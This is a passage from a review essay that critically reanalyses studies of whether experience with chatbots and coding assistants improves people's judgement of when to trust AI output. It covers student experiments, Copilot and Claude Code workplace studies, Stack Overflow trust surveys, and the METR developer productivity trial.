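The gap between belief and performance narrowed by about six points on the probability problem, although Hümmer and colleagues describe it as widening over time. On the profit problem, the gap grew by 11 points between the second and third waves, a period in which they describe the gaps as stable. Because the trend differs between problems, it is weak evidence of a general change in judgement.

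The samples are also very small, so 63.6% must be seven people out of 11 and 93.8% must be 15 out of 16. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. If the two groups are treated as different people, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about .13, so the rise in confidence could easily be due to chance.

The confidence and accuracy figures also don't cover the same people. In the third wave, 16 people answered the confidence question, but the accuracy figure covers all 23. Fifteen of the 16 thought their solution was correct, but only 11 of the 23 solutions were, so at least four of those 15 people were wrong. That makes the 16 overconfident by at least 25 percentage points. For the first wave, the same reasoning can't show whether people were overconfident or underconfident. There is therefore good evidence that people were overconfident at the end of the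 study, but not that their overconfidence had grown.

The group of participants also changed between waves, as some left and others joined. The results are totals for each wave, so they don't show how any one person changed. Students made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the third. The study had no control group of people who avoided AI for six months, and four mathematics problems can't represent everything people ask a chatbot.

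The study also has conflicting results on how well people thought they could check an answer. The share who said they could check whether solutions to complex problems in general were correct fell from 65% in the first wave to 59% in the third. But the share who said they could prove their solution to the profit problem correct rose from 67% to 80%. People may lose faith in their general ability while still feeling sure about the answer in front of them, and it is probably the second feeling that decides whether they check.

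### School mathematics with and without safeguards

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a controlled experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems and then took an exam on similar problems without any help.

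The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups for the practice period. One group had only books and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of the answer.

| | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
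|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the students with GPT Base didn't notice the harm: they didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they had done only about as well as the students with books.

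The students would have found it hard to notice that practising with AI had lowered their scores. The researchers asked them at the end of each session, probably before anyone had a mark back. Even with a mark, no student could compare it with the score they would have got after practising without AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was 0.054, about a fifth of the normal spread between students. A loss that size is clear across a thousand students, but one student would find it hard to distinguish from the effect of a bad day.

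The practice problems also show how students dealt with wrong answers. When the researchers put each problem to GPT Base ten times, using the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Their model of the practice scores allows a rough calculation of what this did. Let e be the share of GPT Base's answers to a problem that contained a logical error. Leaving arithmetic slips aside,

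effect of GPT Base on the practice score = 0.362 − 0.448e

If GPT Base never made a logical error on a problem, it raised the score by about 36 points out of 100. If it always made one, students scored about 9 points lower than those with books. If students had spotted every error and gone back to their own work, they should have done about as well as the group with books. Many therefore probably copied wrong answers, though some may instead have lost time arguing with the program.

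Bastani and colleagues think wrong answers caused little of the harm to learning. GPT Base's errors on a practice problem had no clear effect on the matching exam question, apart from a weak link with arithmetic slips. They argue that students used GPT Base as a crutch and so missed the practice they needed. Today's chatbots get nearly all school mathematics right, which would largely solve the problem if wrong answers were the main cause. But if students learn less because they skip the work, a more accurate chatbot may give them even less reason to do it. The evidence isn't decisive, because the estimated exam loss on problems that GPT Base always got right was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

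The experiment is relevant because checking answers takes skill, though it didn't measure how far students trusted individual answers. A student who hasn't learned to solve a kind of problem will miss more of the errors in a chatbot's solutions to it. If they also believe they have learned it, they may feel safe after checking an answer, even though they couldn't have found the error.

### How the studies compare

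The studies differ so much in what they measured that their results can't simply be added up.

| Study | Length | Sample | What it measured | Direction of change | Was accuracy known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammari and colleagues | About 13 months | 36 undergraduates | Messages and continued use | More use after apologies, more leaving after difficult exchanges | No |
| McNichols and colleagues | Two semesters, different students in each | 203 students | Purpose of messages, marks | No trend in verification reported | Only through marks |
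| *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* | One course | 23 students | Share and type of use, exam scores | Most students seemed to use AI better later on | Only through exams |
| *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* | One semester | 7 of 12 students | Self-rated skills | Better prompting | No |
| Shah and colleagues | A lecture and ten days | 71 students | Trust | Small average rise, with many gains and losses | No |
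| Hümmer and colleagues | Six months | 21, 36 and 23 students and others | Use, confidence, accuracy | More use; overconfidence up on one hard problem, down on another | Yes, on four problems |
| Bastani and colleagues | Four sessions in one semester | Nearly 1,000 pupils | Scores, perceived learning | Lower exam scores without safeguards, which pupils didn't notice | Yes |

Students' use of AI clearly grew in the study by Hümmer and colleagues, and students in two small courses showed signs of learning to work with AI more skilfully. There is much less evidence about their judgement of when to trust it. Only Hümmer and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy more than once, and their groups were too small and changed too much to show a trend.

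### What marks can teach students about a chatbot

Students get marks, which are hard to ignore and show whether their answers were correct. They could therefore learn more from experience with a chatbot than people who use one only for private questions.

How much students learn about a chatbot's accuracy depends on how detailed the marking is. Suppose a student takes six answers on a ten-question assignment from a chatbot, writes the other four herself, and gets eight right. If she sees only the total, the chatbot may have got anywhere from four to six of its answers right, an accuracy of 67% to 100%. If the teacher marks each question, she knows which answers were wrong and can look for a pattern. She would also need to remember where each answer came from, which may be difficult if she gets the work back three weeks later.

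In the StudyChat course, the heaviest tenth of users all averaged at least 92.5% on assignments. Marks that high give students few signs that the chatbot makes mistakes, especially if the students corrected some of those mistakes before handing the work in.

Exams without AI give students a different kind of feedback. In the course described in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students could use the chatbot for all seven assignments but none of the three exams. Among the heaviest users, the lowest exam average was 72.3%, about 20 points below the lowest assignment average. A student who sees a drop like this may realise how much they have been relying on the chatbot, but won't learn which of its answers to doubt. The students who seemed to use AI better after their first midterm may have been responding to this kind of feedback, though nobody tested that.

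Going through a chatbot's errors one by one can change people's minds about it much faster. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed 26 middle-school girls five answers from ChatGPT, three of them wrong. The girls judged the wrong answers to be correct 59% of the time, often because the answers included numbered steps or plausible dates. After the researchers revealed the right answers and discussed them, the girls began to question what ChatGPT could do. This was a single workshop with errors the researchers had picked, so it shows that outside feedback can change students' views but doesn't test the effect of months of use.

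Classmates can also provide feedback. One of the wrong answers was to a long multiplication. In one group, a few girls noticed something odd and worked it out by hand, and others copied them. In that group, 36% accepted the wrong product, compared with 67% in the other group, where very few tried the multiplication themselves.

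## Workers followed over weeks, months and years

Employees learn of some of their mistakes when a colleague rejects their code, a test fails or a customer complains. They also use AI on the same kind of work for months at a time. If experience teaches people when to trust AI, the effect should show among workers whose views researchers recorded before and after they used it.

### Three weeks with Copilot at Microsoft

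In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial among Microsoft engineers in the summer of 2023. They assigned engineers with little or no experience of GitHub Copilot either to use it for three weeks or to avoid generative AI. A third group of existing users kept using Copilot. Participants answered the same questions about AI coding tools before and after, and kept a short daily diary. The final sample had 106 people: 35 new users, 29 in the control group and 42 existing users.

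The table shows new users' average agreement with three statements, where a higher number means stronger agreement.

| Statement | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I like using AI coding tools | 2.72 | 3.61 | below .0001 |
| AI coding tools are useful | 2.93 | 3.51 | .001 |
| AI coding tools generate correct code | 2.71 | 3.00 | .051 |

Engineers' agreement with the statement "I trust AI coding tools" didn't change significantly. Butler and colleagues conclude that regular use led engineers to find Copilot more useful and enjoyable but didn't change how trustworthy they thought it was.

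"Unchanged" is a little too strong for a group of 35. Based on the published p-value, the margin of error for the rise in "generate correct code" runs from about zero to almost 0.6 points, and the usefulness rating rose by 0.6. So engineers may have come to think somewhat better of Copilot's accuracy. Still, the study shows that people can grow much fonder of a tool without a matching rise in trust.

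New Copilot users became more likely to agree that they had a unique set of technical skills, from 4.22 to 4.46. The control group, people who had avoided AI, changed by almost exactly the same amount. Without that comparison, the increase could have been mistaken for an effect of Copilot. Butler and colleagues suspect that constant news about AI had made both groups think about what it couldn't do. News could also affect trust, which is a problem for every study that follows users without a control group.

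The trial's exclusions could also bias its results. About a quarter of those told to use AI never did, and about a quarter of the control group tried it anyway. The researchers left these people out, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly random. This would have excluded engineers who found Copilot useless and gave up at once.

Average trust ratings may also hide what the engineers learned. One wrote in the diary that Copilot's suggestions made sense in C# files but were never relevant in configuration files. Another decided that Copilot was guessing when it worked on the unusual files used to build Android software. The engineers formed these beliefs about where Copilot goes wrong within days. An engineer who comes to trust Copilot more in C# files and less in configuration files could give the same overall rating as before, despite having become a better judge of when to use it.

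Other lessons were harder to turn into a rule. An engineer had asked Copilot to add entries to a file where each entry needs a unique identifier, a long string of random-looking characters. Copilot made up a new identifier the first time, but the next time it copied one from a neighbouring entry. "Now I don't know if I can trust it", the engineer wrote, adding that Copilot wouldn't save any time. A copied identifier looks like a new one, so this user now has to check every entry or write them by hand.

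Before the trial, Butler and colleagues also compared engineers who had used Copilot for at least a couple of weeks with those who hadn't. Far more of the experienced group found AI coding tools useful (86% against 44%), but only about 20% of either group trusted the code, and most people were neutral. This fits the trial's results but differs from the student surveys in which frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, perhaps because engineers see their code fail more often than students see an essay's facts corrected.

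### How delegation grew at Anthropic

A three-week study is too short to show what happens once a tool becomes routine. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and examined their use of Claude Code for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Respondents said they used Claude in an average of 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, because they usually supervised Claude and checked its output.

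Many described starting with simple questions and handing over harder tasks as their trust grew. They preferred to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained or of little consequence, such as throwaway code for an experiment. They mostly kept design decisions for themselves, though they expected this to change as models improved. Usage records also suggest a shift toward harder tasks. Over six months, the share of Claude Code use devoted to building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share for design and planning rose from 1% to 10%.

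Starting with tasks that are easy to check is a good way to learn, because the user finds out quickly whether the answer was right and loses little if it wasn't. But, as with the statistician and the line drawing, success on those tasks is weak evidence about harder ones. The checks also get weaker as the tasks get harder. A user can see whether a small script produces the right table, but a poor design may cause no trouble until the system has many more users.

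Some people started with tasks they couldn't easily check. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which he had first used only for routes he didn't know, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and finally for his daily commute. Similarly, he first asked Claude for code in SQL, a database language he didn't know, while still writing his own Python. Help is most useful in an unfamiliar language, but mistakes are also hardest to spot there. He now follows the map's detours and trusts that "it considered all options". Getting to work shows him that the route works, but he never learns whether another would have been faster.

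How much people delegate also depends on more than trust. Employees handed Claude tasks they found boring and kept the ones that excited them. On average, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude. So someone who delegates more in a dull month hasn't necessarily become more trusting.

The study is weaker evidence of change than its year-on-year figures suggest. Those figures come from Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which asked employees about their current use and their use "12 Months Ago" in the same sitting, so they had to recall the earlier use. People who now rely on Claude may underestimate how much they used it before. The usage records don't depend on memory, but they are totals, so they can't show whether any one person moved from easy tasks to hard ones. Claude also improved over the period, so engineers had good reason to delegate more even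 if they had learned nothing about judging its work.

These workers are also unusual because they build AI models, get early access to new ones and can often read the code Claude writes. Anthropic, which employs them and sells Claude, ran the study and recruited people through internal channels and by approaching them directly, so enthusiasts may have been more willing to take part and critics less willing to speak freely. Anthropic did publish some uncomfortable answers, including worries about losing the skills needed to supervise Claude. But the study didn't measure how many of Claude's mistakes employees caught, so it can't show whether their trust grew faster than Claude's accuracy.

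### When the workplace does the checking

Workers may not need to judge every answer well if someone or something else will check it. Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Context*, interviewed 17 people at a multinational company that designs and makes computer chips, including engineers who were among the heaviest users of its internal chatbots. Accuracy was a secondary worry, even though a mistake in a finished chip is very expensive. Their teams already had routines for verifying designs, and AI-written work went through the same routines. They had more trouble getting the chatbots to take account of how their own team worked.

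This makes it reasonable for an engineer to trust a draft that she would otherwise examine line by line. But it also keeps her from seeing the chatbot's mistakes. If a verification team finds a fault three weeks later and fixes it without asking where the code came from, she learns nothing about the chatbot. When she then uses it to draft a message to a supplier, which nobody verifies, her trust may rest on the work of colleagues who won't check the message.

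A company could record which parts of a design came from AI and tell the engineer when one of them fails, so that she learns about mistakes she missed.

### Four years of surveys of developers

The longest record of trust in AI at work comes from the annual developer survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Different people answer the survey each year. The 2023 results come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) and from Wright (2023), in *Developers*, who reports the shares of respondents who distrusted AI or were undecided. The later figures come from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and *Developer Survey 2025* (2025).

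| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 42% | 27% | 31% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 30% | 27% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% | 22% |

The company announced the last of these results under the headline *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). The group of people who answered the question about trust seems to have changed, so the result may not mean that developers lost trust in AI as they used it more.

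Stack Overflow apparently put its question about trust only to AI users in 2024, but included non-users in 2025. In 2024, about 37,600 respondents said they used AI tools and 37,302 answered the trust question. In 2025, 33,244 people answered it, nearly as many as the 33,662 who said whether they used AI, and about 21.5% of those 33,662 didn't use it. People who avoid AI are likely to distrust it, so including them would lower average trust even if no user had changed their mind.

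The largest possible effect is easy to work out. Suppose that users in 2025 answered exactly as users had in 2024, and that every non-user distrusted AI. Then

trust = 0.785 × 43.0% + 0.215 × 0% ≈ 33.8%

distrust = 0.785 × 30.4% + 0.215 × 100% ≈ 45.4%

The actual figures were 32.7% and 45.7%, so the change in who answered could account for nearly all of the apparent collapse in trust. That is the extreme case, since some non-users must have been undecided or avoided AI for another reason. If 10% of non-users trusted AI's accuracy and 70% distrusted it, trust among users would have fallen from 43% to 39%, and distrust would have risen from 30% to 39%. On that assumption, users became warier, but much less so than the headline implies.

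Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) explains this differently, saying that a neutral option introduced in 2025 spread the answers out. This can't be right, because 27% of respondents had already chosen "neither trust nor distrust" in 2024.

### How average trust can fall while everyone's trust rises

Even if Stack Overflow had asked only AI users every year, falling trust among them wouldn't show that individuals had lost trust. The share of respondents using AI nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the newer users were probably more sceptical, some of them having started only because an employer expected it.

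Suppose that 40 of 100 developers use AI in the first year, and that 50% of them trust it. Two years later they are still using it, and 55% now trust it. Another 40 have joined them. Only 10% of these newcomers trusted AI before they started, and 20% do now. Average trust among users is

(40 × 55% + 40 × 20%) / 80 = 37.5%

Trust has risen in both groups, yet the average among users has fallen from 50% to 37.5%. If the newcomers were instead keener on AI than the existing users, the average could stay level or rise even though trust had fallen. Stack Overflow would have to survey the same developers again to tell these cases apart.

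The site's readership may also have changed. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part, and that Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. The survey had about 31,000 participants in 2026, down from the roughly 65,000 that the response counts imply for 2024. Many developers now take simple questions to a chatbot instead. Those who still visit Stack Overflow, where people answer the questions, may be less impressed by AI than those who have left. This survivorship bias would run in the opposite direction from the one in surveys of chatbot users.

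### A new question in 2026

Respondents to Stack Overflow's latest survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), chose from a list the circumstances in which they trust AI output at work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

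Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI, compared with 31% a year earlier, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 87% includes every answer except "not for most tasks" and "not sure". A developer who "somewhat distrusts" AI and tests everything it writes could have counted as distrustful in 2025 and as trusting in 2026 without changing any belief or habit.

The new question is better in one respect, because it lets people say that their trust depends on the task. Almost half chose the answer about easy verification, which is a sensible rule for deciding when to use AI. But someone who verifies the output hardly needs to trust it. The answer doesn't show whether these developers check the output when they can, or what they do when checking is difficult.

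Frequent users were again more positive. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 62% of all respondents and 71% of daily users had a favourable view of AI. Another survey of developers, *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), found that heavier users trusted the agent somewhat more. They were more inclined to say that they often trust the agent more than themselves, a view held by 36% of all respondents. But they were about as worried as lighter users about relying on AI too much. That answer gives no sign that heavy use makes people more aware of their own complacency, though people who worry about over-reliance may also limit their use, which could hide such an effect.

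### Years in the job and years with the tool

"Experienced" can mean experienced in a profession or experienced with chatbots. A solicitor with twenty years of practice may be new to chatbots, while a trainee in the same office may have used one every day since school. Surveys that group people by years of work, as the 2025 Stack Overflow survey did for trust, compare professional experience.

| Years of work experience | Don't use AI | Use AI daily | Trust its accuracy | Distrust its accuracy |
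|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 15% | 56% | 34% | 43% |
| 5–10 | 17% | 53% | 33% | 46% |
| More than 10 | 23% | 47% | 31% | 47% |

Stack Overflow describes the most experienced developers as the most cautious, but the differences are small and that group also contains the most non-users. If 10% of non-users at every level trusted AI and 70% distrusted it, as in the moderate assumption above, then among AI users trust would be 38% for the least experienced developers and 37% for the most experienced, and distrust would be 39% and 41%. So developers with longer careers seem to use AI less, but there is little sign that long careers make users more sceptical. Senior developers may also work on larger and older programs, where AI could well make more mistakes, so any extra distrust might be justified.

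The two kinds of experience should help at different stages of catching an error. To catch one, a worker has to look closely at the faulty output and then recognise what is wrong with it. Let h be the share of wrong outputs that the worker examines, and r the share of those errors that they recognise. Then

share of errors caught = h × r

Knowing the tool should mainly raise h, because people then know where to look, and knowing the job should mainly raise r. The figures below are invented.

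| Worker | h | r | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the job and to AI | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| New to the job, knows where AI fails | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Knows the job, new to AI | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Knows the job and where AI fails | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Knows the job, has nearly stopped checking | 10% | 80% | 8% |

Either kind of experience doubles the number of errors caught, and having both quadruples it. But an expert who has grown used to accepting AI's work catches fewer errors than a complete beginner who still checks it.

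There is better evidence that knowing the job helps. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, skill in Python helped people find hidden defects, but experience with coding agents didn't. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same agent on the same task. Their results show how expertise helps and how it can fail to help.

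Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions stated, so they needed a stand-in for that information. Without guidance, the agent tended to construct one from the same columns it then used to make predictions. For instance, it might label everyone who works long hours as a leaver and then find that long hours predict leaving. Such a model can score above 90% without containing any evidence about who leaves. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

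Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how their model worked. People with more expertise in data analysis scored 51% on average, and the novices 22%. Two of the eight experts had noticed that their model was circular, and none of the novices had. But three of the experts scored zero. One of them had handed everything to three subordinate agents, ignored their intermediate steps and run out of time before reviewing the result. In the terms above, his h was close to zero, though his r may have been high.

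Participants who had trusted AI more beforehand were much more confident in their finished work (a correlation of .68), but that work was no more complete or valid than other people's. The people who understood their models best spent much of their half hour examining the data, so they completed only 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the rest. A manager who saw only the finished files might well have preferred the work of people who couldn't explain it.

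With 20 participants, these results are suggestive at best. They also don't cleanly separate experience with the job from experience with the tool, because Ma and colleagues measured participants' expertise partly by how often they used AI for data analysis. A better study would recruit people with all four combinations of long and short experience with the job and the tool.

Years of practice may change how well people check more than which checks they choose. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that scientists' methods for evaluating AI-written code hardly varied with how long they had been programming. But two people who both say they ran the code may have checked it very differently, since one may only glance at the output while the other tests a case whose answer she already knows. An engineer at Anthropic described a problem that only the second person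 is likely to notice. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior colleague, and it looked fine to anyone who hadn't seen such solutions fail.

Most of these workers write code, and other jobs give different chances to learn when AI is wrong. A customer-support agent may hear within minutes that an answer didn't help, while a consultant whose client rejects a recommendation may never learn whether it was wrong. Ma and colleagues cite studies in customer support, consulting and programming in which AI helped less experienced workers most, but the finding concerns the quantity and quality of their work. A newcomer can produce far better work with AI and still be unable to tell which parts are wrong.

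Over several years, workers who gain experience with a chatbot may also get less experience of the job itself. Some of Anthropic's engineers worried that they were getting less practice at the skills needed to write code and to criticise it. Others said that Claude had let them learn faster and work in areas they would once have avoided. If the worried engineers are right, a programmer who delegates most of her work to a chatbot for five years could end up with much less than five years' experience of programming.

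## Whether experienced users judge their own results accurately

Judging what one achieves with a chatbot's help is a different skill from knowing when the chatbot is right. People need this skill to tell whether the finished work is correct, how much they have learned and how much time they have saved. For example, a programmer who delegates most of her work to a chatbot may not notice that she is out of practice, because the finished programs look as good as ever.

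### Judging the chatbot and judging oneself

A user can know how accurate a chatbot is and still misjudge his own results. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user knows this. He changes 20 of the answers, sure each time that he is fixing a mistake. Ten of his changes correct mistakes, but the other ten replace right answers with wrong ones. He ends up with 80 right answers but thinks he has 100, so he overestimates his own score by 20 points.

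Similarly, a student may know that a chatbot's proof is correct, follow every line, and wrongly conclude that she could have written it. If she had worked alone, getting stuck would have shown her that she didn't understand. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent answers weaken these signals of difficulty, so people have less reason to question how well they are doing. The review looked only for negative effects, so it can't show how often this happens, but the explanation is plausible. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) uses the term "metacognitive decoupling" for the way AI can separate people's competence from their assessment of it.

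### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 adults in the United States to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, appeared beside each problem, and participants had to message it at least once before answering. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved, how many ChatGPT would have solved alone, and how many they would have solved without it.

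| Score out of 20 | Participants' estimate | Actual average | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Participants without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.5 | 2.2 |

(The actual score without ChatGPT comes from 3,543 people who did the same problems in an earlier study. Differences are calculated before rounding.)

Participants overrated their own results by about 18 percentage points. Much of this error may have come from overrating ChatGPT. About 59% described relying on it heavily, and someone who copies answers from a source they think is right 89% of the time will expect a high mark. Participants were also poor at picking out their mistakes. Their confidence averaged 82% in right answers and 77% in wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.62 (0.5 is chance).

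The second experiment, with 452 people, offered a bonus for accurate estimates and included a group without AI. People with ChatGPT solved 13.3 problems and thought they had solved 17.1. Those without it solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. ChatGPT raised scores and estimates by almost the same amount, so people overestimated their scores by nearly four problems with or without it. This result doesn't support the headline of HIIT's news item *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which came from Aalto University, where the study's lead researchers work. The first experiment did find greater overestimation among people using AI, but it compared them with participants from an earlier study, so the second experiment is the fairer comparison.

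ChatGPT seemed to change who misjudged their own performance. In a statistical analysis, the groups without AI showed the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which weaker performers are worse at judging how well they did, but people with ChatGPT showed no clear sign of it. However, ChatGPT also brought most people's scores close together, which left less difference between strong and weak performers and made the effect harder to detect.

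### Why AI literacy is not the same as experience

People who said they understood the technology better overestimated their results more. The correlation between self-reported technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation between people. These people expected higher scores but did not score higher. In the second experiment, their confidence was also a poorer guide to which answers were right.

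Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the HIIT news item that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence", but the evidence doesn't show that one causes the other. Participants rated their own literacy on a questionnaire after the test, and someone who overrates their test score may overrate their knowledge of AI for the same reason. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

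Literacy is also a weak indicator of how long someone has used a chatbot. A student can learn how language models work in a lecture and hardly ever use one, and some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees used chatbots every day but could barely explain them. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, regular use accounted for only about 17% of the variation in scores on another measure of literacy. The part of Fernandes and colleagues' questionnaire closest to measuring experience asked about practical use of AI, and scores on it had no significant link with overestimation in either experiment.

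### Feeling that one understands

People can also overrate what they have learned. The Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's design affects this tendency. The study randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four versions of a chatbot for a single session. One version gave full answers in the usual way. The others asked users to explain the answer back in their own words, confronted them with counterarguments, or offered hints instead of solutions.

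Participants used the chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a coin-weighing puzzle. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, and a researcher marked their answers.

Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but averaged 1.90 out of 3 on the marked question. People who had to explain the answer back rated their understanding slightly lower (4.32) but scored higher (2.36). One of them said, "I had to check just to be sure if I understood it right". Explaining an answer may restore some of the difficulty that a fluent chatbot removes.

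But the difference in marks on the concept could be due to chance (p = .073), and the paper doesn't clearly report a test of the difference in felt understanding. The strongest result was on the puzzle, where people who got hints did much better than users of the ordinary chatbot, who averaged 1.40 out of 4. The paper's discussion contrasts that 1.40 with the rating of 4.65, but the rating was for the concept and the score was for the puzzle, so the comparison exaggerates the mismatch.

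A rating of 4.65 is not a predicted mark, so the difference between the two wouldn't measure bias. Everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary chatbot makes people more overconfident than a textbook does. The three alternative versions also offered summaries and quizzes that the ordinary one lacked. Most participants already used language models often for their studies, yet some evidently felt surer than their marks justified. Eleftheriou and colleagues didn't compare heavier with lighter users.

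### Four weeks of judging news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news headlines, each with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

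| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, after the discussion compared with before | +21.3 percentage points on average |
| New items right after chatbot use, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 percentage points |
| Items at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 percentage points (not significant) |

The paper's abstract gives the first two figures as 21% and 15.3%, but they are percentage points. If accuracy had started at 70%, a drop of 15.3 points would be a relative fall of about 22%. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* correctly gives the decline in percentage points but wrongly describes the baseline as performance before the study started. The baseline was the unaided judgements at the end of the first session.

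Judgements at the start of each session are better evidence of lasting skill. Scores on these had fallen by 6.8 points by week four, with a margin of error ranging from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point gain. A month with the chatbot therefore probably didn't make people much better at judging news alone, but there isn't good evidence that it made them lastingly worse. The clearer decline came immediately after chatbot use, when people increasingly took fake stories for real ones. They may have been tired, or less alert after relying on a chatbot that was nearly always right, since the researchers had removed the six items it misjudged in advance.

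The study had no control group, so the researchers compared participants' later results with their own earlier ones. People who judged news for a month without AI might also have grown bored and careless. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another ten for failing attention checks, so survivorship bias may also have affected the results.

About a quarter of participants (18 of 67) came to feel over the month that the chatbot was teaching them to spot false information. One first complained that it didn't cite its sources, but by week four said it had taught them to compare several credible sources. Comparing sources may be a useful habit even if it didn't help participants judge a headline and picture alone.

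Rani and colleagues contrast these 18 people's confidence with the fall in accuracy, but that fall is an average for all 67 participants, so some of the 18 may have improved. The researchers sorted people into groups by their written answers, and the groups seem to overlap, since two participants are each presented as examples of two different groups. Participants rated their confidence in every item, so comparing each person's ratings with their accuracy would better test whether people noticed how they were doing.

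### Developers who felt faster

Users can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR with 16 programmers. They worked on large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

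The researchers measured the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted for how difficult the programmers expected each task to be. The last column below applies each figure to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
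| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

In one study, programmers estimated that using AI had shortened their tasks by a fifth, when it had actually lengthened them by almost as much. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% reduction in time and machine learning researchers 38%.

The programmers seem to have judged individual suggestions critically while misjudging the AI's total effect on their work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Screen recordings showed that when they could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Some found that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

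Because the study included only 16 programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. AI also had less to offer people who already knew their projects well. Becker and colleagues caution that the result could differ with newer tools, or with smaller and less familiar projects.

### AI now probably saves time, but nobody knows how much

Newer tools have probably changed the result. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new programmers 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more.

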